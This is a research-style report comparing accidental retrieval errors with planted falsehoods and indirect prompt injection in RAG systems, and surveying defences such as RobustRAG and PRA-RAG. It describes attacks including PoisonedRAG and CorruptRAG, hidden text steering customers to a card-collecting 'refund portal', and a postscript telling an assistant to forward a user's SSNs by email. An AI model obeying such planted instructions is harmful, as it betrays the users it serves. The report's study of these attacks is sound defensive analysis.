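# Accidental and Planted Errors in Retrieved Text: How Much Each Matters to Ordinary Users of AI Systems

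## How retrieved text reaches a language model, and the ways it can be wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and a language model answers from them. Without these documents, the model can draw only on its training, which stopped at some past date and left out most private files. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes that fetch current web pages (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025, *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*). Companies build similar systems over their own manuals, contracts and help pages.

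Retrieved text can be wrong by accident, because the page is about something else, because it is out of date, or because its author made a mistake. Someone may also have planted false or manipulative text where an AI system will find it. Either problem can give the user the same bad answer.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a customer buys shoes from Marlow's, an invented shop, and asks an AI assistant how long she has to return them for a refund. The right answer is 30 days.

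The system fetches text from a collection of documents called a corpus. For a public assistant the corpus is the web, and for a help bot on Marlow's site it is the shop's files. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a four-stage pipeline on the pattern common in industry. Software first cuts the documents into pieces ("chunking"). It then searches for pieces that resemble the question, sorts those candidates again more carefully, and passes the best ones to the language model.

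The search usually works by turning the question and every piece of text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, write the step as

R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

Here q is the question, D is the corpus, Dᵢ is one document in it, and k is how many documents to keep. E turns a text into a list of numbers, and σ measures how close two lists are, which reflects how close the texts are in subject. The formula has no term for whether a document is true, how old it is, or why somebody wrote it. Web search engines try to rank misleading pages lower, but the basic method does not.

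This first search is rough because it must be fast. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes the usual remedy, in which a second, slower and more accurate model re-sorts the candidates. The system then keeps only the top few.

Only a small amount of text reaches the model. In a test meant to resemble real use, Cattan and colleagues took the top ten Google results for most of their questions and kept one segment of 512 tokens from each page (a token is a word or a piece of a word). That gave the model about 5,000 tokens, or a few printed pages, from the whole web. Each piece of text that reaches the model is a passage, and all the passages for one question together are the retrieved context.

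Cutting pages into short excerpts can also make sources seem to contradict each other. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Cattan and colleagues found that Google's short snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles show that these dates belong to different events in the company's history.

The language model then writes the answer. Tran and colleagues express this step as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where F is the model and P is the standing instructions from whoever built the system. The formula leaves out the model's own knowledge, meaning what it can answer from training alone. If the retrieved passages don't help, the model may answer from that knowledge instead, and the user may not be able to tell.

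Many assistants add citations at the end. Careful readers can use these to check the answer, but Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) warned in *Not what you've signed up for* that citations may also make people trust the answer too much. An answer is ungrounded if its cited sources do not fully support it, though it can still be correct. An answer can also match its source exactly and be wrong because the source is wrong.

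This process can fail even when every document is sound. In one case that Leung and colleagues describe, the system split the text just after the sentence that named a company's new online booking platform. The next piece began with "The launch of this user-friendly platform", and the model replied that the platform's name was not specified. In another case, the search missed the passage that explained why the Philippines gets so many typhoons, because the passage referred to it only as "the country". Leung and colleagues deliberately left attacks and faults in the corpus out of their list of failures.

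### Instructions and documents in one stream

The model receives its standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one continuous text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a financial assistant whose context contains an instruction to be helpful and concise, the user's questions about a company called ACME, and passages from ACME's financial results.

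Developers try to label the parts of a model's input by source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, assigns every message a role, such as developer, user or tool. When a tool fetches a web page, the software adds the page to the conversation as a tool message. Tool messages have "No Authority" by default, so the model should ignore any commands in them unless a more trusted instruction gives those commands authority.

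That is a rule about how the model should behave, but the underlying system does not enforce it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing language models with databases. A programmer can send a database its command and the customer's data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and the model may obey a line hidden in one candidate's CV that tells it to approve the CV for interview.

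Telephone networks once had a similar problem, because control signals travelled on the same line as voices and a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Nobody has yet found an equivalent for language models, so developers rely on training. OpenAI, for instance, trains models on tasks where instructions conflict, so that they learn to favour the more trusted one. David C thinks measures like this can reduce the risk but may never remove it. Only testing can determine how often models still obey the wrong text.

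An out-of-date help page can cause harm without containing any commands. It would mislead even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data.

### Six types of bad text

The table uses the refund question to illustrate six types of passage. In each example, the model relies on the bad passage, which it will not always do.

| Type | What is in the passage | What the customer may hear |
|---|---|---|
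| Off-topic | Marlow's advice on cleaning suede | That the assistant found no refund period, or a guess from the model's own knowledge |
| Distracting | Marlow's rule that customers can exchange sale items within 14 days | 14 days |
| Outdated | A 2022 help page with a 60-day refund period, which the shop has since shortened | 60 days |
| Natural misinformation | A forum post complaining that Marlow's "only gives vouchers", by someone who leaves out having lost the receipt | That Marlow's does not give refunds |
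| Planted falsehood | A "returns guide" with a 7-day period, which a rival seller wrote for AI assistants to find | 7 days |
| Planted instruction | The correct 30 days, plus hidden text telling AI assistants to send customers to a "refund portal" | 30 days, and a link to a site that collects card numbers |

Off-topic, distracting or outdated passages can do damage even if nobody wrote anything false. The suede advice may be excellent, the 14-day rule is correct for exchanges, and the 60-day page was accurate in 2022.

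An off-topic passage mostly wastes space that a useful one could have had. A distracting passage is more dangerous because it looks relevant, lacks the answer, and pulls the model towards a wrong one. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, treat distraction as a matter of degree. They tell a model to answer from one irrelevant passage or else abstain, and score the passage by the probability that the model fails to abstain. They also describe four ways such a passage can come about, all easy to imagine for Marlow's:

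- It covers a neighbouring topic, like the exchange rule. (Their own example is a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth and a passage with his son's.)
- It describes a hypothetical case, such as what the period would be if Marlow's sold only online.
- It mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it: "It is a myth that Marlow's gives you 90 days."
- It offers a wrong answer with a hedge, for instance that the period "may be" 60 days.

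Natural misinformation is false or misleading text that people wrote for other people. Some of it is plain error. Cattan and colleagues cite a page that gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of a television season, when the season ended that day. Much of it is harder to identify. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit posts about political claims and observed that misleading posts rarely contain an outright falsehood. They mislead through framing and omission, as does the voucher complaint, which correctly says that the shop refused a refund but leaves out the reason.

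A real search will often return several of these at once, next to Marlow's actual policy. This is called conflicting context, where passages support different answers or contradict the model's own knowledge. The right response depends on why they disagree, and Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, set out the options. If the question has several correct answers, the model should combine them, and if the topic is contested, it should present the views neutrally. It should prefer the newest page when the facts have changed, and ignore a page that is wrong. These rules are sensible for honest sources, but someone who knows them can exploit them. For example, a system that prefers the newest page will tend to favour a false page published yesterday.

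### Planted falsehoods and planted instructions

Security researchers often discuss planted falsehoods and planted instructions together. Planting instructions is usually called indirect prompt injection, and NIST lists poisoning a system's document collection as one technique for it. Tran and colleagues distinguish planted documents that serve as misleading evidence from those that carry an instruction. Their distinction is more useful here because the two kinds of document work differently and call for different defences.

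With a planted falsehood, the model works as its developers intended. It finds a passage about Marlow's refund period and reports the number in it. Even a model that never obeyed commands in fetched pages would report 7 days. Defending against this requires judging sources, for example by comparing the passage with Marlow's own site, which gives a different figure.

With a planted instruction, the model treats part of a document as an order. The page may contain no false statements, so fact-checking it would not help. The possible harm is also wider, because it includes anything the system can do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to email to colleagues. The article has a postscript with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward whatever turns up. An assistant without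 access to email could not do that, but it could still produce a false summary, conceal a source or insert an advertisement, all of which Greshake and colleagues list among the aims of such attacks. For an assistant that only answers questions, planted instructions and planted false claims can therefore cause much the same harm.

Either kind also has to get past the search. A planted page that never ranks among the top few passages does nothing to anyone.

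### Authors, motives and the person harmed

Three parties matter in the refund example: the customer, the author who misleads her without meaning to (like the employee who forgot to take down the 2022 page), and the author who wants to change the answer she gets.

Many people fall between the careless author and the hostile one. A marketer publishes a page comparing shoe shops on their own site, and words it so that search engines and AI assistants will pick it up. A propagandist publishes articles in the same way. Both publish openly and neither has broken into anything. A false claim is natural misinformation if they write it for shoppers or voters to read, and a planted falsehood if they write it for an AI system to repeat. Many presumably want both, since search marketing has always relied on a machine to reach people.

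This makes planted falsehoods hard to count. The 7-day claim could come from a rival or from a blogger who misread the policy, and the two pages might be identical word for word. Planted instructions are easier to recognise because they are addressed to the machine, but the motives behind them also vary. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, note that site owners, contributors and adversaries can all put them in web pages. Google's security team searched for such text in 2026 and sorted what it found by purpose. Some authors were playing pranks, some wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context, and others were promoting a business or trying to keep AI systems away. Some were trying to steal data or delete a visitor's files. All of these count as planted instructions under the definition used here, though a request to add context to a summary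 would not harm most readers.

Planted text, or indirect prompt injection, comes from a third party and hardly ever from the customer herself. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to get a model to ignore its restrictions. NIST observes that in many cases the person harmed by indirect prompt injection is the system's main user, though others can suffer too, including Marlow's, which loses a sale. Accidental and planted errors reach the same customer through the same few passages, so it is fair to compare them as two sources of harm to one person.

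The risk to the user depends on how often each type of text is retrieved, how often the model adopts it, and how much harm results. One bad answer may lose the user a refund, while another may expose their card details. The exposure rate is the share of questions for which a given type of text is among the passages fetched. The adoption rate is the share of those cases in which the model repeats the false claim or follows the planted instruction. Researchers can measure adoption in a laboratory by giving a model a passage of their choice. To measure exposure, they need real questions, a real corpus, and a way to tell which type of text was retrieved.

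## Theory: errors that occur by chance and errors chosen by an attacker

For each type of bad text, the harm to expect over a period is the product of five numbers:

expected harm = N × c × f × a × h

The harm from each type of bad text is N × c × f × a × h. N is the number of questions people ask, c is the share of those questions for which the corpus holds bad text of that type, and f is the share of those cases in which the system retrieves it, so c × f is the exposure rate. The adoption rate is a, and h is the average harm when the model adopts the error. Adding the products for all the types gives a rough total, because one answer can go wrong in two ways at once.

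It is hard to guess which type of error does more damage, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an assistant answers a million shopping questions a year. Outdated pages exist for 20% of the questions, the system fetches an outdated page in half of those cases, the model repeats the old information 30% of the time it is fetched, and each mistake costs the customer £5. Outdated pages then mislead 30,000 customers, who lose £150,000 in total. Now suppose planted text exists for only 0.1% of the questions and the system again fetches it half the time, but the model adopts it in 60% of those cases and each mistake costs £500. Planted text then misleads 300 customers, who also lose £150,000 in total.

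### What an attacker can change

To affect c, an attacker has to get text into the corpus. This is easy on the open web, where anyone can publish a page. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also mentions open platforms such as Wikipedia and vendors who resell third-party data. Adding text to a company's private files is harder. People who make ordinary errors usually have access already, and their errors build up as old pages stay online.

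An attacker can raise f by writing text that the search step is likely to retrieve. Tran and colleagues describe an attack called PoisonedRAG, which builds each false passage from one part tuned to match the question and another that states the wrong answer. Accidental errors are not tuned this way, though a popular page that contains one may still rank well.

Researchers disagree about how far a system can rely on search rank as a defence. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that a system should trust the top web search results more, because more than two decades of work against search manipulation have made those positions hard for attackers to win. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, assume that an attacker can fake both rank and date, and they rely on neither. Shen and colleagues' argument is reasonable for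 large web search engines, but it applies less well to a help bot that runs a plain embedding search over a folder of files.

An attacker can also raise the adoption rate by putting in more effort. In CorruptRAG, an attack that Tan and colleagues use in their tests, the attacker plants a single passage that calls the correct answer outdated and gives a false "latest" one. An attacker can try several drafts on a copy of the model and publish the one that works best. Nobody refines ordinary errors this way, but some are persuasive anyway. For example, Marlow's 2022 help page has the advantage of really being from Marlow's, which a rival would have to fake.

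An attacker also chooses the question and the wrong answer, and will tend to choose ones where there is money to be made. They cannot make more people ask a question, but they can pick a popular one or write for many at once. Tran and colleagues cite UniC-RAG, a method that groups likely questions and tunes a small set of texts to cover them all. If the attacker concentrates on questions where exposure, adoption and harm are all high, filling in the formula with averages from different sets of questions will give too low a figure.

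Attackers must gain enough from planting errors to justify all this effort, while ordinary errors occur without any deliberate effort and affect every subject at once. The formula therefore doesn't show which source causes more harm today, but it does show that the numbers for planted errors can rise quickly if attacks become worthwhile.

### Average-case and worst-case reasoning

Average-case reasoning about these risks means working out how often a system answers wrongly, given the questions people actually ask and the passages the search returns. Worst-case reasoning means setting a limit on the attacker, such as control of one passage in ten, and looking for the worst answer that any attacker within that limit could cause.

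Xiang and colleagues write the worst case as

M(r′, correct answer) ≥ τ for every r′ the attacker can cause

Here r′ is an answer under attack and M is a score for its quality. The attacker may insert k′ passages with any content, in any position, and may know everything about the system. If M is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then τ = 1 means no attacker within the limit can make the system answer that question wrongly. Testing known attacks cannot establish this, and Xiang and colleagues point to many defences that passed their first tests and then failed against a stronger attack.

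Average-case figures suit decisions that depend on how many wrong answers there are. If Marlow's has a month of staff time and can use it either to delete old help pages or to filter hostile text, it should count wrong answers by cause. It should do the same when choosing between two search tools.

Whether the help bot may issue refunds or read customers' email is closer to a worst-case decision, because one attacker who finds a working method can repeat it until somebody notices. A clean record from when the bot could only answer questions is also weak evidence about what will happen once attackers have something to steal.

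Worst-case reasoning leaves out how often the worst case happens, so a shop could spend its whole budget defending against an attack nobody attempts. It also depends on the limit on how many passages the attacker controls, because an attacker who controls all ten can always win.

### Ten passages about a refund

Suppose the system fetches ten passages about Marlow's refund period, each wrong with probability 0.1, and goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, the chance that six or more are wrong is

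Σ C(10, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(10−i), for i from 6 to 10, or about 0.00015

C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose which i passages are wrong. The result is about one in 6,800 questions. This slightly overestimates the risk, because six independent mistakes would probably not all give the same wrong period.

| Where the ten passages come from | Chance that six or more are wrong |
|---|---|
| Ten independent sources | 1 in 6,800 |
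| Five copies of one source, five independent sources | 1 in 24 |
| Six or more copies of one source, the rest independent | at least 1 in 10 |
| Ten copies of one source | 1 in 10 |
| Three passages from an attacker, seven independent sources | 1 in 39 |
| Six passages from an attacker | certain |

In the rows without an attacker, each passage is as reliable as before, with one in ten wrong on average. Copying alone makes a wrong majority about 680 times as likely. Six copies among the ten passages are enough, because six is a majority.

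If an attacker plants only three of the ten passages, at least three of the other seven must also be wrong by chance, and must give the attacker's answer, for that answer to win a majority. Six planted passages would be a majority on their own.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between. If errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and any two have correlation ρ, then k sources are worth

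k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. The formula is meant for measurements, such as arrival times, so it applies only loosely to a claim that is either right or wrong.

### Copied errors without an attacker

Copying on this scale happens without anyone trying to deceive. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, collected flight data from 38 websites in December 2011. For each item, such as a departure time, they compared the most common value across the sites with the airline's own, and the two matched 86.4% of the time.

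Li and colleagues then found five groups of sites that seemed to share data. One group of five sites was right only 71% of the time on average, and a group of four only 53%. When they kept only one site from each group, the most common value was right 92.7% of the time, which eliminated nearly half of the earlier errors.

Copying a good source did much less damage. Among 55 sites with stock prices, eleven took their data from one company, which was right 92% of the time. Removing those copies, and the copying between one other pair of sites, raised the figure only from 90.8% to 92.3%. These figures are old and come from tables of data, so they aren't error rates for today's web pages, but the mechanism is the same.

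Outdated claims are especially likely to agree with each other, because they were once correct. If a dozen voucher sites copied Marlow's 60-day period in 2022, all twelve became wrong when the shop changed it. Li and colleagues checked a small sample of disagreements by hand and attributed 34% of those about stocks and 11% of those about flights to outdated data. One stock site had stopped updating its data.

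Errors can also match when nobody has copied anything. Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues (2015), in *Fusing Data with Correlations*, give the example of programs that use the same rules to extract facts from web pages and can all misread a page in the same way.

A system could try to count each original source once, but copies are hard to recognise. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports that a check for similar wording never caught an article that a language model had rewritten. A second check, which looked at whether a report added new names and quotations, caught most rewrites by one model but only 17% of natural articles derived from the same source. Language models do not reliably discount repetition themselves. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites work in which repetition from one source swayed models as much as real agreement between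 several sources. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), instructions to consider credibility and repetition weakened this bias but did not restore a consistent preference for the more credible sources in most models.

For a majority rule, whether errors are independent therefore matters as much as whether they are deliberate. Ten copies of an honest mistake can give the wrong answer a majority, while an attacker who plants only one passage usually cannot.

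### Answering from each passage separately

If a model reads all ten passages together, one bad passage can sway the whole answer. RobustRAG, the method that Xiang and colleagues propose, limits this by having the model read them apart:

1. The system splits the passages into groups, by default one passage per group.
2. It asks the model the question once for each group, and the model may reply "I don't know".
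3. It collects keywords from the replies, counts each keyword at most once per reply, and drops those with low counts.
4. It asks the model the question again, with the remaining keywords and none of the passages.

Suppose seven passages lead to the reply "30 days", one planted passage leads to "7 days", and two lead to "I don't know". With the default settings for short answers, a keyword stays in only if its count reaches 3 or one-fifth of the number of replies that gave an answer, whichever is lower. Here eight replies gave an answer, so the threshold is 1.6 and "7 days", with a count of 1, drops out. If only five passages had led to an answer, the threshold would have been 1 and "7 days" would have reached the last step.

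For longer answers, a second version of RobustRAG chooses one token at a time. The model reads each passage separately and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. No probability can exceed 1, so one planted passage can shift a token's total by at most 1. If the two highest totals are too close, the system uses the token that the model would choose without any documents.

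The proof is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions. Inserting k′ passages pushes the k′ lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten, so the system counts the answers from the rest. If the leading answer leads the next by more than k′, the attacker cannot change the winner. For free text, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords an attacker could add or keep out, run the last step on every possible combination, and take the lowest score as the guarantee.

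They tested this on 100 questions from each question set, with passages from Google. When an attacker controlled one passage in ten, two small models were guaranteed to answer 69 to 71% of the multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38% of the short-answer ones correctly. The guaranteed share fell as the number of bad passages rose, reaching zero at five in ten. These figures are minimums, so actual accuracy can be higher. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, Mistral-7B with the keyword version was guaranteed to answer 26% correctly, but it answered 62% correctly under the planted-instruction attack that Xiang and colleagues tried.

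RobustRAG loses some accuracy when nobody is attacking. Xiang and colleagues found little or no loss on most short questions, but Mistral-7B's score for writing biographies fell from 78 to 65 out of 100 with the keyword version. Shen and colleagues, who propose a rival method, retested that version with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 67% to 60%, and the biography score fell from 81 to 61. In the original tests, RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system.

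Shen and colleagues' own method also gets a separate answer from each passage. A second model then looks for pairs of answers that contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest group of passages without a contradiction. If the second model never made a mistake, this would remove every malicious passage as long as fewer than half of the passages were malicious. With realistic mistakes, the proof holds only when there are many passages and at most one-fifth of them are malicious. It also assumes that mistakes on different pairs are independent, and an attacker could undermine that assumption by finding wording that confuses the second model.

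### Combining the passages first

PRA-RAG, which Tan and colleagues published in July 2026, combines passages before the model answers. By default, the system fetches eight passages and forms every set of three, which gives 56 sets. It turns each set into an embedding and finds the set whose embedding is at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the 56 embeddings. It then averages the embeddings of the three passages in that set, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and the model answers from the average. The idea is that the embeddings of sets without a planted passage will lie close together.

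Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far planted passages can move this centre. In the exact version, the centre moves by at most 2R, where R is the radius of a ball that still contains a majority of the sets after any change the attacker is allowed to make. The faster version they use has a limit of three times its estimated radius. The limit applies to embeddings and does not guarantee a correct answer. In one test with Mistral-7B, the average limit was 1.37 radians, or 78 degrees. This is a loose limit, because two embeddings 90 degrees apart have no similarity by the usual measure.

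The proof also requires most of the sets to be clean:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

K is the number of passages, ε is the number of bad ones, and n is the size of each set. Eight passages form 56 sets of three, of which 35 are clean if one passage is bad and only 20 if two are. The guarantee covers one bad passage in eight, or two in twelve, well short of half the passages.

To conclude that the chosen set is itself clean, Tan and colleagues must also assume that every set with a planted passage lies some distance from the cluster of clean sets. This assumption may fail for a copy of Marlow's returns page with a single number changed. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar assumption for a filter based on a model's internal states, but caution that not every factually wrong document will satisfy it.

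In practice, PRA-RAG did well against the attacks its developers tried. When one passage in eight was planted, it cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate against Mistral-7B from 46% to 1% on the Natural Questions dataset. Without an attack, using PRA-RAG lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy only from 61% to 60%, but it lowered Vicuna-7B's from 67% to 53%. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG.

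### Where the guarantees stop

RobustRAG's proof does not depend on who wrote the bad passage or why. The k′ passages may contain anything, including a blogger's mistake or an outdated help page, so a guarantee against one hostile passage also covers one mistaken passage. Good results with ordinary errors, however, are weak evidence of how a system would handle the worst text somebody could write.

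Accidental errors also make attacks easier by reducing the right answer's lead. Suppose an attacker adds one passage to nine others, of which five support 30 days, three support the old 60 days, and one is off-topic. The right answer led by two before the attack, so one planted passage cannot overturn it. A second could eliminate the lead, and the attacker would only have to repeat the existing error.

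Xiang and colleagues accept that no method of this kind can work unless useful passages outnumber malicious ones. They add that a human with only the same passages would do no better. Off-topic passages don't count towards that majority, so if only two of the ten mention the refund period, two planted ones are enough for a tie. Even a single planted document can get past such a defence. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) found that a defence in the style of RobustRAG reduced these single-document attacks on three question sets but did not stop them.

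The majority can also be wrong without an attacker. Suppose Marlow's changes its refund period this morning, so that its own page is right and nine voucher sites are out of date. All the methods above would favour the old answer. A system that gave priority to the official or newest page could get it right, but RobustRAG is designed to ignore dates and rankings, so in this case its defence against hostile text makes outdated text more likely to cause a wrong answer.

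Some answers need two passages together. One page may list a pair of shoes as "final sale" while another rules out refunds on final-sale items, and a customer needs both to learn that she cannot return the shoes for a refund. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) examined 700 questions from HotpotQA, a set built to require evidence from more than one article. For 502 of them, exactly one of the necessary paragraphs contained the answer. A majority rule does not work in such cases because the necessary passages do not each give the answer. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage could answer and suggest breaking harder ones into simpler parts.

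### Planted instructions and systems that can act

A false claim causes harm by making the assistant do the user's task badly. If an assistant relies on a false claim that Marlow's refund period is 7 days, it may give the wrong answer or, if it can file returns, fail to file one. Such mistakes can cost the user money, and a false account number could lead the assistant to send a payment to a thief. But no false claim about refunds would give an assistant a reason to search the customer's email.

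A planted instruction can do that because it gives the AI system a task separate from the user's question. The attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask, since any question that brings up the page is enough.

Security engineers call this kind of problem a confused deputy. Someone uses a program's permissions to do something they aren't permitted to do themselves. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which a RAG workflow revealed text from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

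Majority rules offer only partial protection against planted instructions. RobustRAG helps when the instruction is meant to produce a wrong answer. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with one planted passage in ten, the attacker's chosen answer appeared in at most 15% of cases. But RobustRAG's proof covers only the text of the final answer. If the model can send email while it reads a passage, it can follow a planted instruction to do so before the system compares the replies. Tan and colleagues designed PRA-RAG to counter false text and largely leave planted instructions aside.

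A system can avoid that failure by giving the model no tools while it reads. Removing a permission entirely is even simpler, because it prevents harm from that action regardless of the adoption rate.

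## Experiments with ordinary retrieval errors

Six experiments published between 2024 and 2026 measured adoption rates, or something close to them, for distracting passages, wrong facts and natural misinformation. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest, OpenAI's o4-mini, came out in April 2025. Results on the older models show what kinds of text have misled language models, but current models may do better.

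### Distracting passages

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) tested four small models from 2023 (Llama 2, Falcon, MPT and Phi-2) on 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, the models received a Wikipedia passage known to contain the answer, along with other passages that a search tool had ranked highly but that lacked the answer.

With only the correct passage, Llama 2 answered 56.4% of the questions correctly. One distracting passage placed before it cut this to 42.8%, a loss of 13.6 percentage points. Cuconasu and colleagues give 25% as the largest effect of a single distracting passage, but this is a relative fall, equal to about a quarter of the correct answers. With 18 distracting passages and the correct one in the middle, Llama 2 got 18.0% right.

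Part of this loss came from adding a second passage on any subject. When Cuconasu and colleagues used a random Wikipedia passage instead of a distracting one, Llama 2's accuracy fell by 7.8 points, to 48.6%. A passage that resembled the question lowered it by only 5.8 points more. Phi-2 was affected mainly by distracting passages. With the correct passage first, a random one lowered its accuracy from 44.4% to 43.3%, while a distracting one lowered it to 35.9%.

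Larger amounts of random text sometimes improved accuracy. When Llama 2 had four ordinary search results, adding 15 random passages raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may spread the model's attention more evenly, but they have no full explanation.

When Cuconasu and colleagues repeated the test with ADORE, a better search model trained to separate useful passages from near misses, Llama 2's accuracy with one distracting passage fell further, to 40.7%. A near miss that a good search tool fails to filter out is presumably also harder for the language model to recognise.

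Amiraz and colleagues found the same pattern a year later, using their score for how distracting a passage p is for a question q. The score, called the distracting effect, is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where P is the probability that the model abstains by replying "NO-RESPONSE". A score near 0 means the model almost always recognises that the passage is useless, and a score near 1 means it almost always answers anyway. The score is cheap to compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer. It has a flaw, though. A model that ignores the passage and answers correctly from its own knowledge also gets a high score. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to compare passages for the same question.

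One test question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distracting passage mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* but calls its connection to the song a popular misconception. The passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for the small model Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* even when it also had a passage naming *Honeysuckle Rose*.

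Amiraz and colleagues found that passages the search ranked higher were more distracting on average. After a more accurate model re-sorted the results, the irrelevant passages near the top were even more distracting. Passages that distracted one of the seven models tested also tended to distract the others.

To see how much this matters when the answer is available, they paired the correct passage with either a weak distracting passage (score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). They tried the two passages in both orders and averaged the results.

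| Model | Accuracy with the correct passage only | Points lost with a weak distracting passage | Points lost with a hard distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

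Even the largest model, which lost the least to hard distracting passages, lost 5.9 points. All seven models came out in 2024, so these results are historical.

Amiraz and colleagues deliberately looked for distracting passages, so their figures for hard passages describe a bad case. Besides ordinary search results, they used a search designed to avoid the answer and passages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for this purpose. For about 48% of questions, one of these other methods produced a more distracting passage than ordinary search with re-sorting did. Weak passages did much less harm, with losses of 0.5 to 5.4 points.

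Distracting passages do more harm when the correct passage is missing. In a separate test with five passages per question, Llama-3.1-8B answered 56.7% of the Google questions correctly if at least one passage was relevant and 12.8% if none was. Amiraz and colleagues then trained it on 800 questions with hard distracting passages. Its accuracy rose to 32.0% without a relevant passage and to 59.8% with one. Training can therefore reduce this weakness, which is one reason to expect newer models to differ.

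### Passages that contradict what the model knows

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, studied passages that answer the question directly but wrongly. They collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a real document containing the answer. They then changed the answer in the document by varying amounts. For example, they multiplied a dose by factors from 0.1 to 10, or changed the name Bob Green to "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

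The edits were artificial, but many resembled ordinary mistakes. A dose 50% too high could be a misprint or come from an old guideline, and one ten times too high could result from a misplaced decimal point.

Wu and colleagues asked each model the question with and without the document. The cases where the model was right on its own and the document was wrong give an adoption rate:

| Model (all from 2024 or earlier) | Adopted the false value when its own answer was right | Adopted the true value when its own answer was wrong |
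|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |

The last column shows why developers can't simply train models to distrust documents. GPT-4o answered only 9% of the news questions correctly on its own, but 97% with the right article. A model that always kept its own answer would never repeat a false value from a document, but it would get most news questions wrong. Claude Opus did best because it rejected more false values than GPT-4o and accepted true ones about as often.

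Models adopted false values less often as those values became less plausible. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. When the document gave 45 mg, GPT-4o repeated that figure, but when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it still answered 20 mg. A model's own knowledge therefore protects fairly well against a misplaced decimal point but poorly against small errors, which users are also less likely to notice.

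Wu and colleagues also measured how confident models were, where word probabilities were available, by averaging those probabilities over the answer each model gave without the document. The more confident a model was, the less often it used the document's value. Each 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of using that value by 4.5 points where the effect was strongest and by about 1 point where it was weakest.

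This suggests that adoption would be higher for facts a model has never learned. An assistant may have learned roughly the right dose of a common drug, but it probably hasn't learned Marlow's refund period. If the only page it finds gives 60 days, it would have no other figure to compare that with.

A wrong document also has more influence alone than alongside others. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents on similar subjects, GPT-4o's adoption rate fell from 58% to 38%, and Claude Opus's fell from 29% to 24%. The added documents also reduced Claude Opus's accuracy when it had a correct document, from 94% with that document alone to 84% with all five.

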